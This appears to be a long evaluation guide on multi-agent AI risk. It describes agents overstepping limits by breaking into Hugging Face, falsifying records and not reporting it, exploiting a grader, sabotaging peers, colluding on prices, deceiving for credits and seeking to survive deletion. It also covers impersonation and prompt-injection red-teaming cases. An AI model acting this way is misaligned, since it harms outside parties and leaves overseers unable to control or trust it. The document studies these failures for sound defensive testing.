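The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. It made errors that took some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, and it once reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking title, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators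 could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of it.

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. As far as the investigators could tell, all of these falsifications were small tests.

The set of transcripts seems nearly complete for the main message board. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents look for the author of each. The agents found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and a likely author for six more. With one message unaccounted for, the 95% upper bound on the missing share is about 4.7%, which fits the investigators' estimate that the set covers over 95% of the board's authors by activity. After their second visit, the investigators had only an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set turned out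 to contain only about 30% of the activity related to the attack.

The order of events is less certain than it appears in the timeline. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In a test on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but where clock sightings were sparse, an estimate could be hours off, which could reverse who appears to have influenced whom.

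Finally, nobody could repeat the incident. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, and says even its own researchers can't use it. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented the outside investigators from testing their explanations on the model.

### Did contact make the agents worse?

The transcripts are consistent with two plausible explanations of why so many agents on the board attacked Hugging Face. Contact with other agents may have led them to do things they would not have done alone, or the board may have gathered agents that were already looking for ways to cheat.

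An agent usually came across the board because it was stuck and had started searching the package store for a way around its task. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. Agents on the board therefore had harder tasks and had been trying for longer than the rest, and either difference could explain a greater willingness to break rules. We can't use the transcripts to separate these effects from the effect of contact, because OpenAI selected nearly all of them by searching for agents that had used the board, leaving almost no agents that stayed away for comparison.

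Some evidence suggests that contact mattered. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The message clearly changed what hundreds of agents were working on, but it may have redirected agents that were already breaking rules elsewhere without making any of them more willing to do so. Agents had also broken rules without any encouragement. On 8 May, before the first note, an agent tried to reach the internet through the package store because it could not open the files for a spreadsheet task.

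Anderson concludes that the group probably made its members' failures worse, but says it is unclear by how much. Agents that were already cheating may have been more willing to accept their peers' conduct as an excuse, which could also explain why none of them reported the attack.

The group's ability to learn about the scoring after an agent had shut down came from interaction, since no agent could do this alone. Its willingness to attack, however, could be inherited, amplified or composition-induced, in Yang and colleagues' terms. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same tasks and budgets to two randomly chosen groups of agents, one sharing a package store and one in which each agent has its own. Contact made the agents more willing to attack only if those sharing a store tried to break into outside systems more often.

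Even this comparison would be flawed, because OpenAI trained the main model during the weeks when agents could already use improvised message boards. In one of the training runs that produced it, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this communication began as a side effect of teaching models to work together through an official tool. An agent with a store of its own might therefore still act as if it had peers. To measure the full effect of contact, researchers would also need a version of the model that had never interacted with other agents in training.

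### METR's proposals for independent investigations

METR had asked for the means to run such comparisons a month before the report appeared. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log serious incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. METR wants them to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a more thorough investigation, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first.

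The investigation of the Hugging Face attack met some of these requests. OpenAI handed over the transcripts, invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps, and let them question nine researchers. But the investigators could not run the main model, and their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the training. A company could keep a dangerous model available for investigators to run in a sealed environment with no shared services. Sealing the environment would be difficult, since OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents the first time.

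### How far the incident generalises

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from peers to occur together. The main model was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, and it ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's standard product instructions and software cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run OpenAI tested.

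These results are a good reason not to apply the 90% figure to commercial products, but they are weaker evidence that a group of agents with the safeguards on would be safe. OpenAI produced the results itself after the incident and does not say how many runs it reviewed. Its description of the first experiment also does not mention a message board, so the agents may have been working alone.

Even if the safeguards make each agent a hundred times less likely to cause an incident, a large group can still be likely to cause one. Suppose one agent in ten would find and share a way into another company's systems, and the safeguards reduce this to one in 1,000. In a group of 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one does it is still about 70% (1 − 0.999^1200). The safeguards would presumably also stop most of the other agents from using what it shared, but an evaluator would have to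 test the whole group to confirm this.

The circumstances may also be less rare than OpenAI suggests. The first notes in May came from an agent that could not open the links in a spreadsheet task and another that was missing a file of protein data, not from hacking tests. Office agents often meet dead links and missing files, and OpenAI says that it can't make sure every training task is solvable as intended. OpenAI's agents also exchanged messages outside the package store, on the German wiki they took over, described earlier. Anderson adds that the UK's AI Security Institute saw agents running on an Anthropic model coordinate across test runs that should have been separate, so the behaviour is not unique to one company's training.

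Anderson draws four general lessons, which the incident supports to different degrees.

- Safe agents do not necessarily make a safe group. The attack supports this for what the group could do, but less clearly for its willingness, because many of the agents were already misbehaving.
- Many agents can fail at once without sharing a secret long-term goal, because they run on similar models and meet the same trigger. The rapid switch to Hugging Face on 11 July is a good example.
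- Groups of rogue agents will tend towards more ambitious goals than their members, since an agent with a large goal has more need of help. Anderson calls the evidence for this mixed. The agents at OpenAI never went beyond trying to pass their test.
- Training agents to cooperate can encourage collusion, while training them to resist one another can encourage conflict. The attack illustrates only the first half. For the second, Anderson cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents conflicting goals in a shared codebase, and they sabotaged one another's work.

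Anderson's other main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 used one instance of Claude to split its attacks into harmless-looking tasks and other instances to carry them out. Neither the model's refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped the campaign, because the harm was hard to see in any one task. The division of labour looks similar to that at OpenAI, but the two cases call for different tests. In the espionage campaign, people planned the attack and hid its purpose from the agents, so an evaluator should check whether a monitor that sees all the tasks together can recognise the purpose. At OpenAI, no human planned the attack, and many agents wrote down that it was out of scope. In that case, an evaluator should look for channels through which agents can reach one another and observe how agents use those channels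 when they get stuck.

The second test takes little effort to run on the purchasing system. The evaluator could order a part that no supplier sells, leave the four agents running for longer than a normal order takes, and read everything they write to the shared memory. A note from the researcher asking the payer to use its bank access to look something up would be a warning sign, even if the payer ignored it. In May, OpenAI's agents had also started with a request, in their case for a missing file.

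## Building and running a simulation of interacting agents

A tester who orders a part that nobody sells and reads what the four purchasing agents write to their memory is already running a small simulation. A fuller simulation needs a *testbed*, the controlled environment in which the agents run. For the purchasing system, the testbed could connect the real agents and their shared memory to a fake mail server, a fake bank and saved copies of web pages.

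### The failure to look for

The evaluator should first choose which failure to test for, because that determines how many agents the testbed needs, how long it must run and what to record. Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes that they consider especially important when one organisation controls all the agents. The examples in the table apply them to the purchasing system.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
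|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error spreads, and other agents reinforce it | The mail reader misreads a quantity, and the planner orders ten times too much |
| Communication failure | Agents misinterpret or lose information, or get stuck in a loop | The note "price excludes delivery" never reaches the planner |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | One doctored invoice fools both the planner and the payer |
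| Conformity bias | Agents confirm one another's errors instead of checking them | The payer accepts an odd price because the planner accepted it |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes a wrong assumption about what another knows or will do | The planner assumes that the mail reader has verified the account number |
| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues its own objective sensibly, and the group does badly | The planner bargains prices down, the payer delays payments to save cash, and suppliers stop delivering |

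Reid and colleagues judge any such test by its *validity*, which includes whether it measures what it claims to, gives consistent results and agrees with real-world outcomes. They recommend combining simulation with observational data, comparisons against a baseline and red-teaming, because they don't expect a simulation to achieve validity alone. The testing should proceed in stages that gradually increase the harm a failure could do. For example, a simulation of the purchasing system could show whether a fix stops the fraudulent payment, but not how many fraudulent emails the company will receive.

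A test for one of these failures should include a condition in which the failure can't occur. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a good example. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. Facts known to all the agents favoured the worse option, but individual agents held private facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the better one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups on Anthropic's other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence but failed when it was spread across a group.

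Because the researchers arranged the common facts to mislead, these percentages do not estimate how often real groups decide badly. The scores also do not distinguish between an agent never mentioning its private fact and the other agents ignoring it. The evaluator would have to read the messages to know which problem to fix.

Another of Anthropic's experiments shows why it is risky to test for only one failure. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions per episode using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy on a route-choosing task, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Because the scouts were scripts rather than live models, every model faced the same liar. Telling agents to distrust their peers would probably raise scores on this test, but Anthropic points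 out that it would make them worse at pooling private facts. An evaluator who ran only the scout test could recommend a change that makes the group ignore the one agent that has noticed a fraud.

### How many agents, and which models

A testbed should have as many agents as the deployed system. Choosing the number is harder when the deployed system will grow, because some failures appear only in larger groups. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game together over 12 hours. The games were all bad, but the researchers mainly wanted to know what share of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the shared version. That share fell as the groups grew, steeply for the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 agents using these models opened 876 and 980 proposals, respectively, and completed few of them. Telling the agents which teams to form,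 or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their proposals, mainly because their agents hardly touched one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 completed most of its proposals while its agents worked on shared files. A low failure rate can therefore mean that the agents barely interacted. An evaluator should measure how much agents interact, for example by counting how often one agent reads something another wrote, before concluding that their interaction is safe.

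The choice of models matters because copies of one model tend to act alike. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly began sending requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Copies are the right choice for a company that will deploy copies, but a poor one for simulating a market in which other companies bring their own agents.

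*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents that all ran on one model with a group that ran on several. The agents lived in a simulated town with over 40 locations, more than 120 tools, and live weather and news. Ten agents lived there for 15 days, each with a role such as engineer or conflict mediator. They had to maintain their energy to survive and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The study used five copies of the town that started out the same except for the models. Four copies each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

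| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the population around it, which they call *normative drift*. The tenfold drop for Grok looks like the best evidence for this, but the Grok town died out within four days, so its rate covers only the early period. If violence in the mixed town was common early and rarer later, the Grok agents there could have a lower average even if they behaved no better at first. Comparing the first four days of both towns would be a fairer test, and the researchers have released the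 logs needed for this.

The evidence that mixing with other models made Claude agents misbehave is much weaker. Verdict reported that Claude-based agents turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town, but the paper counts three explicit violations in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claude agents. Agents on the same model also differed widely. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, and the third committed three. The researchers would need several towns of each kind to know what mixing does, because agents vary so much within one town and influence one another, so they are not independent observations.

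### Who can communicate with whom

An evaluator should start with the topology of the deployed system and then remove one link at a time, because changing several things at once makes the result hard to interpret. Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, which Anderson cites as a reason for caution about coordination, had this problem.

Anthropic gave each of 45 agents its own machine, access to a shared forum and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the code. With Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21.

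The group also processed more text than the independent agents, 27 million tokens against 6.5 million. It found 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens, while the independent agents found 3.2. However, about half of the group's finds were outside the core directories to which the independent agents had been sent. In the core directories alone, the group found about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure.

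The experiment does not show what the forum contributed, because the agents in the group could also choose where to search. Anthropic would need to compare them with 45 agents that had the same freedom and the same number of tokens but no forum. It would also need to repeat the runs, since it describes only one run of each method.

The group found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, when the agents ran on Opus 4.8, the group found 41 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 14, with three in common. Someone who uses only one method will probably miss many vulnerabilities that another method would find.

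Agents can also keep communicating after a link between them is removed. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product in a *Bertrand game*, in which sellers set prices and buyers go to the cheapest. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

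Economic theory predicts that this can happen without any agreement. Suppose *n* sellers keep the price high and share a total profit of *π* per round, so that each gets *π*/*n*. A seller who undercuts the others slightly gets almost all of *π* once, and then nothing if they respond with a price war. If profit in the next round is worth *δ* times as much as profit now, keeping the price high pays when

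*π*/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) ≥ *π*, so *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

To sustain high prices, sellers need a discount factor *δ* (the weight they give to future profits) of at least 0.67 when there are three of them and 0.875 when there are eight. Agents that care enough about later rounds may therefore keep prices high simply because they were told to maximise profit, so changing the model might not help.

Equal prices don't prove collusion either, because sellers in fierce competition would also end up with equal prices, close to the wholesale price of 10. The evidence for collusion is how far prices stay above 10, but Anthropic doesn't report prices for the games without direct channels, or how many games it ran.

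In the purchasing system, the shared memory resembles the listings board. If an evaluator cuts the link between the researcher and the planner but leaves both with access to the memory, the two agents are probably still connected. If a cut changes nothing, the evaluator should check for another route between the agents before concluding that the link was harmless.

### What the agents share

Shared state lets one agent's discovery reach all the others. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a group of Google DeepMind agents working on 71 mathematics problems with a shared knowledge library. After the group correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to exploit the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the library, and 27 minutes later the group had "solved" the other 34. The researchers classed 9% of the agents as exploiters and another 5% as converts,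 which hesitated before joining in. Another 24% refused to cheat and took steps such as alerting others. A test in which each agent kept its own notes could have found the flaw in the grader, but not how quickly the exploit would spread and invalidate the group's results.

The evaluator also has to decide what each agent may do to the shared state. This choice can greatly affect the outcome, as Anthropic's experiment with conflicting goals shows. Three copies of a model worked on a shared machine, each with instructions to translate the same program into a different language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, the agents generally concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

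Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how they ended. In 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never settled.

The 98% figure should not reassure an evaluator much. Anthropic counts some Mythos 5 episodes as truces even though one agent locked the others out before reversing this. In the purchasing system, locking the payer out for an hour would matter even if the agents later apologised. In several episodes, the agents reached a truce by holding a speed contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for. The Rust agent had privately considered which apparently neutral measures would favour Rust.

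Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real deployments, but the results do not show how often agents with conflicting instructions meet. The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. A testbed needs to give agents the same rights they have in deployment, because extra rights will produce conflicts that could not occur in practice and missing rights will hide the worst outcomes. Giving all three agents the same target language would show how much of the sabotage came from their conflicting instructions and how much from unexpectedly finding other agents on the machine.

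### How long to run it

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's introduction to its own platform, argues that ordinary benchmarks are too short to reveal coalitions, drift and changes in how agents govern themselves. The first study's results only partly support the case for long runs, because violations in the five towns had diverged within the first week and the outcomes were essentially fixed by then. The second week added little information about which towns would do badly, although the researchers could not have known this without running it.

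A run is probably too short if the total number of failures is still climbing when it ends, as it was in the Gemini town. If the total has levelled off, the reason may be that fewer agents are still alive. In the mixed town, violations rose quickly and then levelled off, but seven of the ten agents were dead by the end. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had saturated or that the group had begun to restrain itself. Counting violations per living agent per day would distinguish restraint from a fall in the number of agents.

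For the purchasing system, the evaluator should measure the simulation's length in orders rather than days, because simulating time without orders adds nothing to the test. Suppose a test plants a false account number for one of 300 suppliers and then runs 200 orders, spread evenly at random. The chance that no order goes to that supplier is 51% ((1 − 1/300)^200), and the system would then pass without ever using the false number. With 1,000 orders, the chance is under 4%. The evaluator could also keep the test at 200 orders and reduce the number of suppliers to 20, if a shorter supplier list doesn't change how the agents work.

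### What to disturb

A *disturbance* is an event that the evaluator introduces to see how the agents respond, such as a fraudulent email, a missing file or a failed tool. Some failures occur without one, as when the agents' own requests overflowed the job queue. The evaluator should run the testbed undisturbed first, then add one disturbance at a time and vary when it occurs. If a failure is just as common without the disturbance, something else is causing it.

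In September 2026, Emergence AI centred its second study, Emergence World 2, on disturbances. Groups of ten agents lived in parallel towns for 16 days. The disturbances included phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*). Another was a false report that human lawmakers were about to shut the town down, according to *Нова притеснителна симулация*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. In one case, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When agents believed that people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

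There were eight towns, though Barkley counts seven. Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026) reports that seven ran on a single model each and the eighth mixed several. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, also counts eight populations and links to Emergence's own report.

The agents' language became hard to follow, and this finding attracted the most attention. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that the share of messages the researchers could not understand approached 55% in the town running on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 50% with GPT-5.5, passed 40% with Claude Opus 4.8, and reached 20% with DeepSeek v4 Pro. It was almost always below 5% with the Qwen and Mistral models. The Grok town died out on the fourth day, as in the first study. Some of the new terms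 were easy to work out. In the mixed town, for instance, agents used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an independent check that settles a dispute.

The agents' language alone doesn't establish that they tried to be less transparent than the company expected, though Emergence's chief executive, Satya Nitta, sees clear evidence that they did. Groups can settle on shared words without intending to hide anything. Baronchelli has studied this process for twenty years and has seen it happen in simple mathematical models, in groups of people and among language models. A newcomer to an office would also struggle to follow messages between colleagues who had worked together for weeks, and the press accounts don't include such a human comparison.

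It is also unclear how much the disturbances contributed to the new language. Barkley says the language developed after them, but La Nación reports that the share of incomprehensible messages rose sharply in the first days. Each model had only one town, so there was no undisturbed copy for comparison.

Both studies come from Emergence, which Exame describes as a start-up that provides infrastructure for multi-agent systems. The company benefits commercially when customers believe that such systems need new forms of testing and control. Exame also notes that the second study has not been peer reviewed. The conflict of interest doesn't make the results wrong, and outsiders can check the released logs for at least the first study.

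### What to record

Emergence World records every action, message, memory entry, vote and tool call with its context. The most useful record was the ledger of the agents' credits. Akkil and colleagues had a Gemini model search the logs for deception, then checked each flag against the ledger and other records of what had happened. Of 28 flags in the mixed town, they confirmed 12, found seven to be wrong and could not verify nine. Some of the wrong flags were for agents that had truthfully reported a theft. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns.

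The ledger also revealed deceptions that the crime statistics had missed. The Claude town had no thefts, assaults or arson, but it had the most confirmed deceptions. In 18 cases, agents begged for credits by claiming to have none when the ledger showed they had some. An evaluation that counted only the use of prohibited tools as failure would have rated this town safe.

An evaluator should therefore keep a record of the simulation's true state that the agents can neither see nor change. For the purchasing system, this would include each supplier's real account number, the fair price of each part and the simulated bank's balance. The evaluator can then score payments automatically, without interpreting the agents' messages. This matters more if the messages become as hard to read as those in Emergence World 2. Exame reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack also had trouble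 with the agents' compressed messages. The evaluator still needs the messages to explain any failure the record reveals, so they should be saved too, along with the model versions and regular copies of the shared memory. If reviewers often can't confirm suspected failures, the logs are incomplete.

### How many times to repeat it

Akkil and colleagues ran each version of their first study "several times" but published figures from one run of each, chosen as representative. They say that the overall outcomes were consistent between runs and that they make no statistical claims about which models are better. Consistency over a few runs is weak evidence that further runs would end the same way. If three runs out of three end the same way, the chance that the next one ends differently could still be as high as 63%, using the earlier bound for clean records, (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. It takes 59 consistent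 runs to bring that bound below 5%.

Nobody is likely to run a simulated town 59 times, because that would take about 370 billion tokens. Emergence World 2 made over 850,000 calls to its models and generated nearly 50 billion tokens, or about 6 billion per town. Anthropic could run 120 or 400 episodes per model because each lasted no more than four hours. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20% with 80% probability takes about 200 independent runs of each version, which is feasible only for short scenarios.

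An evaluator can combine the benefits of long and short runs by using a few long runs to discover failures and many short ones to measure them. When a long run of the purchasing system ends in a bad payment, the evaluator can restore the copy of the memory from shortly before the failure and restart from there 200 times. This gives the failure rate from that starting point, but not the chance of reaching it, which can only be estimated with more long runs.

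Other researchers should also be able to repeat the test. Emergence has released the prompts, settings and logs of its first study, and anyone repeating it can turn off the live news and weather to keep conditions identical. No one will be able to repeat the study exactly once the companies withdraw the models it used.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in 2025, is an open-source testbed that can be run with any choice of models. It simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others respond for businesses. In Microsoft's experiments, the best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search function worked perfectly, and results got much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast responses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. A fraudster could exploit the same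 bias in the purchasing system by answering every request for a quote within seconds. The evaluator can check for this bias by giving the planner the same offers many times in shuffled order and counting how often it chooses the first one.

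## Red-teaming a live system with human attackers

A simulation tests only the disturbances its designer thought of. Human attackers come up with others, and if they attack the live system, its mail server, permissions and memory are real, and so is the damage. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks attacking a group of agents that had email, long-term memory and shell access. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes what happened, including several mishaps useful to anyone planning such an exercise.

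### Planning the exercise

The system's owner should agree in writing which agents, accounts and machines the attackers may touch. Anyone else whose systems an attack could reach must also agree, which for the purchasing system includes the bank and the mail provider. A written agreement does not stop the agents from contacting people outside the exercise. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posing as an agent's owner told it to spread an invented accusation against a fictional person. The agent emailed everyone on its mailing list, and the accusation stayed off Moltbook, a public social network for agents, only because the agent's account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. The company should therefore set the purchasing system's mail server to deliver only to test addresses during the exercise.

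Attackers should be able to reach only what the owner can lose without serious harm. Shapira and colleagues gave one agent an invented owner with a made-up social security number and bank account, so leaking them hurt nobody. But when another agent wiped its own mail configuration to protect a secret, its real owner had to reinstall it by hand. The purchasing company could create fake suppliers whose bank accounts it controls, keep only a small sum in the payment account, and check before the test that it can restore the shared memory from a backup.

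At least three people need separate jobs: one attacks, one judges whether an attack worked, and one watches the system and can stop it. The person watching needs to know what the attackers are doing. During one two-week exercise, an agent's owner shut it down because it seemed stuck in an endless exchange with another agent, but a participant had been sending occasional messages to keep them talking.

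*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found durations ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. Half an hour is too short for any attack that plants something in memory and waits for an agent to use it. Attackers also need time for failed attempts. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one found a way that worked.

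Before the exercise starts, the organisers should define a *breach* by the state of the system, not by what the agents report. The agent that wiped its mail configuration announced that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. For the purchasing system, a breach could be money reaching an account that is not on a verified list, or one supplier's prices reaching another supplier.

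The exercise should stop if an attack affects an outsider, if losses pass an agreed sum, or if the person watching can't be reached. Individual attacks need limits as well. One researcher tested whether large attachments could overload an agent's mail server and stopped once the owner confirmed the overload. After the exercise, someone has to check for anything the agents left running. When a researcher asked an agent to monitor a file, the agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that setup was complete.

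The record of each finding should include the same information as a simulation's logs, plus everything the attackers sent and a copy of the system's memory from just before the attack. Someone else can then repeat the attack, preferably ten or twenty times.

The record should also include the instructions given to the attackers, because they influence the results. Feffer and colleagues produced 45 versions of instructions that five organisations had written for human red-teamers, and gave them to an AI model that used the same attack method throughout. Across 22,500 attacks, instructions with examples of harm led to more successes, and instructions with explicit definitions of harm led to fewer. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than those in between. People may respond differently, but they too will look mainly for the problems their instructions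 describe. If the purchasing company asks its attackers to misdirect payments and they don't report any overpayments, it shouldn't conclude that nobody can persuade the planner to overpay by 4%.

### What the researchers broke

*Agents of Chaos* tested six agents running on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual machine, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite its own standing instructions. People and agents talked to one another by email and on the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, but most of the attacks came from other people.

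Some of the failures needed only one agent. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number included. Another agent, Ash, noticed a different account number when a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted him as the owner. Testing only the original channel would have missed this failure. On the researcher's orders, Ash deleted its memory files and handed over administrative control.

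In another case, the takeover could have happened with only one agent, but the presence of others made it worse. A researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The document was on a website where the researcher could keep editing it. He added special days with their own rules, and on one of them Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. Ash also passed the link to Jarvis without being told to, though the case does not show that Jarvis obeyed the rules. The purchasing system would have the same weakness if its shared memory contained a link to a supplier's web page and the agents treated that page as instructions.

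One failure did need a second participant. A researcher asked Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time, and the exchange went on for at least nine days. It used only about 60,000 tokens, but nothing in either agent's setup would have ended it. A script that always replied might have kept a single agent going just as long, and running one would show whether the second agent mattered. In an earlier conversation on the same shared channel, Flux had mistaken its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code so that the two could compare.

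### What the agents resisted

The agents also withstood attacks that looked at least as dangerous. One agent refused to broadcast a message designed to make other agents leak data, whether the instructions arrived in encoded text or in an image. A researcher told Jarvis, which had leaked the contents of an email, that the bank account number in a stored email was wrong and pressed it to correct the file directly. Jarvis had the access to do so but kept refusing. This attack resembles the fraud in the purchasing example, though the fraudster there needed only an ordinary email.

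Contact between agents sometimes helped. A researcher asked Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, to move a file for her. Mira complied, but Doug refused. When they later compared notes, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying.

In another test, a researcher emailed both agents claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the email, and each took the other's agreement as confirmation. But they had checked the claim by messaging that same Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled. They would have rejected the email even if it had been true, so an evaluator should not count this as evidence that the agents can recognise a stolen account.

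### Why the study reports cases and not rates

The paper describes eleven failures and five sets of attempts that the agents resisted. These counts can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the researchers changed their approach as they learned what worked and did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so the total number of attempts is unknown. Shapira and colleagues aimed only to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, and one example of each is enough for that.

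Case studies also show how a failure happened, which the owner needs to know to fix it. Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could prevent from those they consider more fundamental. Storing the owner's permanent account number in Ash's instructions would partly fix the impersonation on Discord. Shapira and colleagues do not expect a comparable fix for prompt injection, because a model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text.

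### Public competitions

To get rates, organisers need many attackers, fixed scenarios and a count of every attempt. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, held a large one on agent security from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report the results. Gray Swan held a successor at the end of that year, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

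| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |

In the spring competition, participants tried to make agents with simulated tools break their own rules, for example by having a medical clerk agent reveal another patient's records. They did not know which model they were attacking. An AI judge assessed each submission, and human experts heard appeals. Participants got every model to break its rules in every type of scenario.

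About 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 out of 1.8 million), although the paper reports an average attack success rate of 12.7%. It divides successes by user sessions, and one session can presumably contain several attempts. Both figures can be right, but comparing the wrong one with another study's rate could introduce an error of almost a factor of four. The average rate was 27.1% for attacks hidden in content that the agent read and 5.7% for attacks typed directly to it. This is a bad sign for the purchasing system, because its mail reader and researcher mostly read text written by strangers.

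Many attacks also worked on models they weren't designed for. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou said that 15 to 50% of attacks transferred. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. A company that builds all its agents on closely related models therefore risks the monoculture collapse described earlier.

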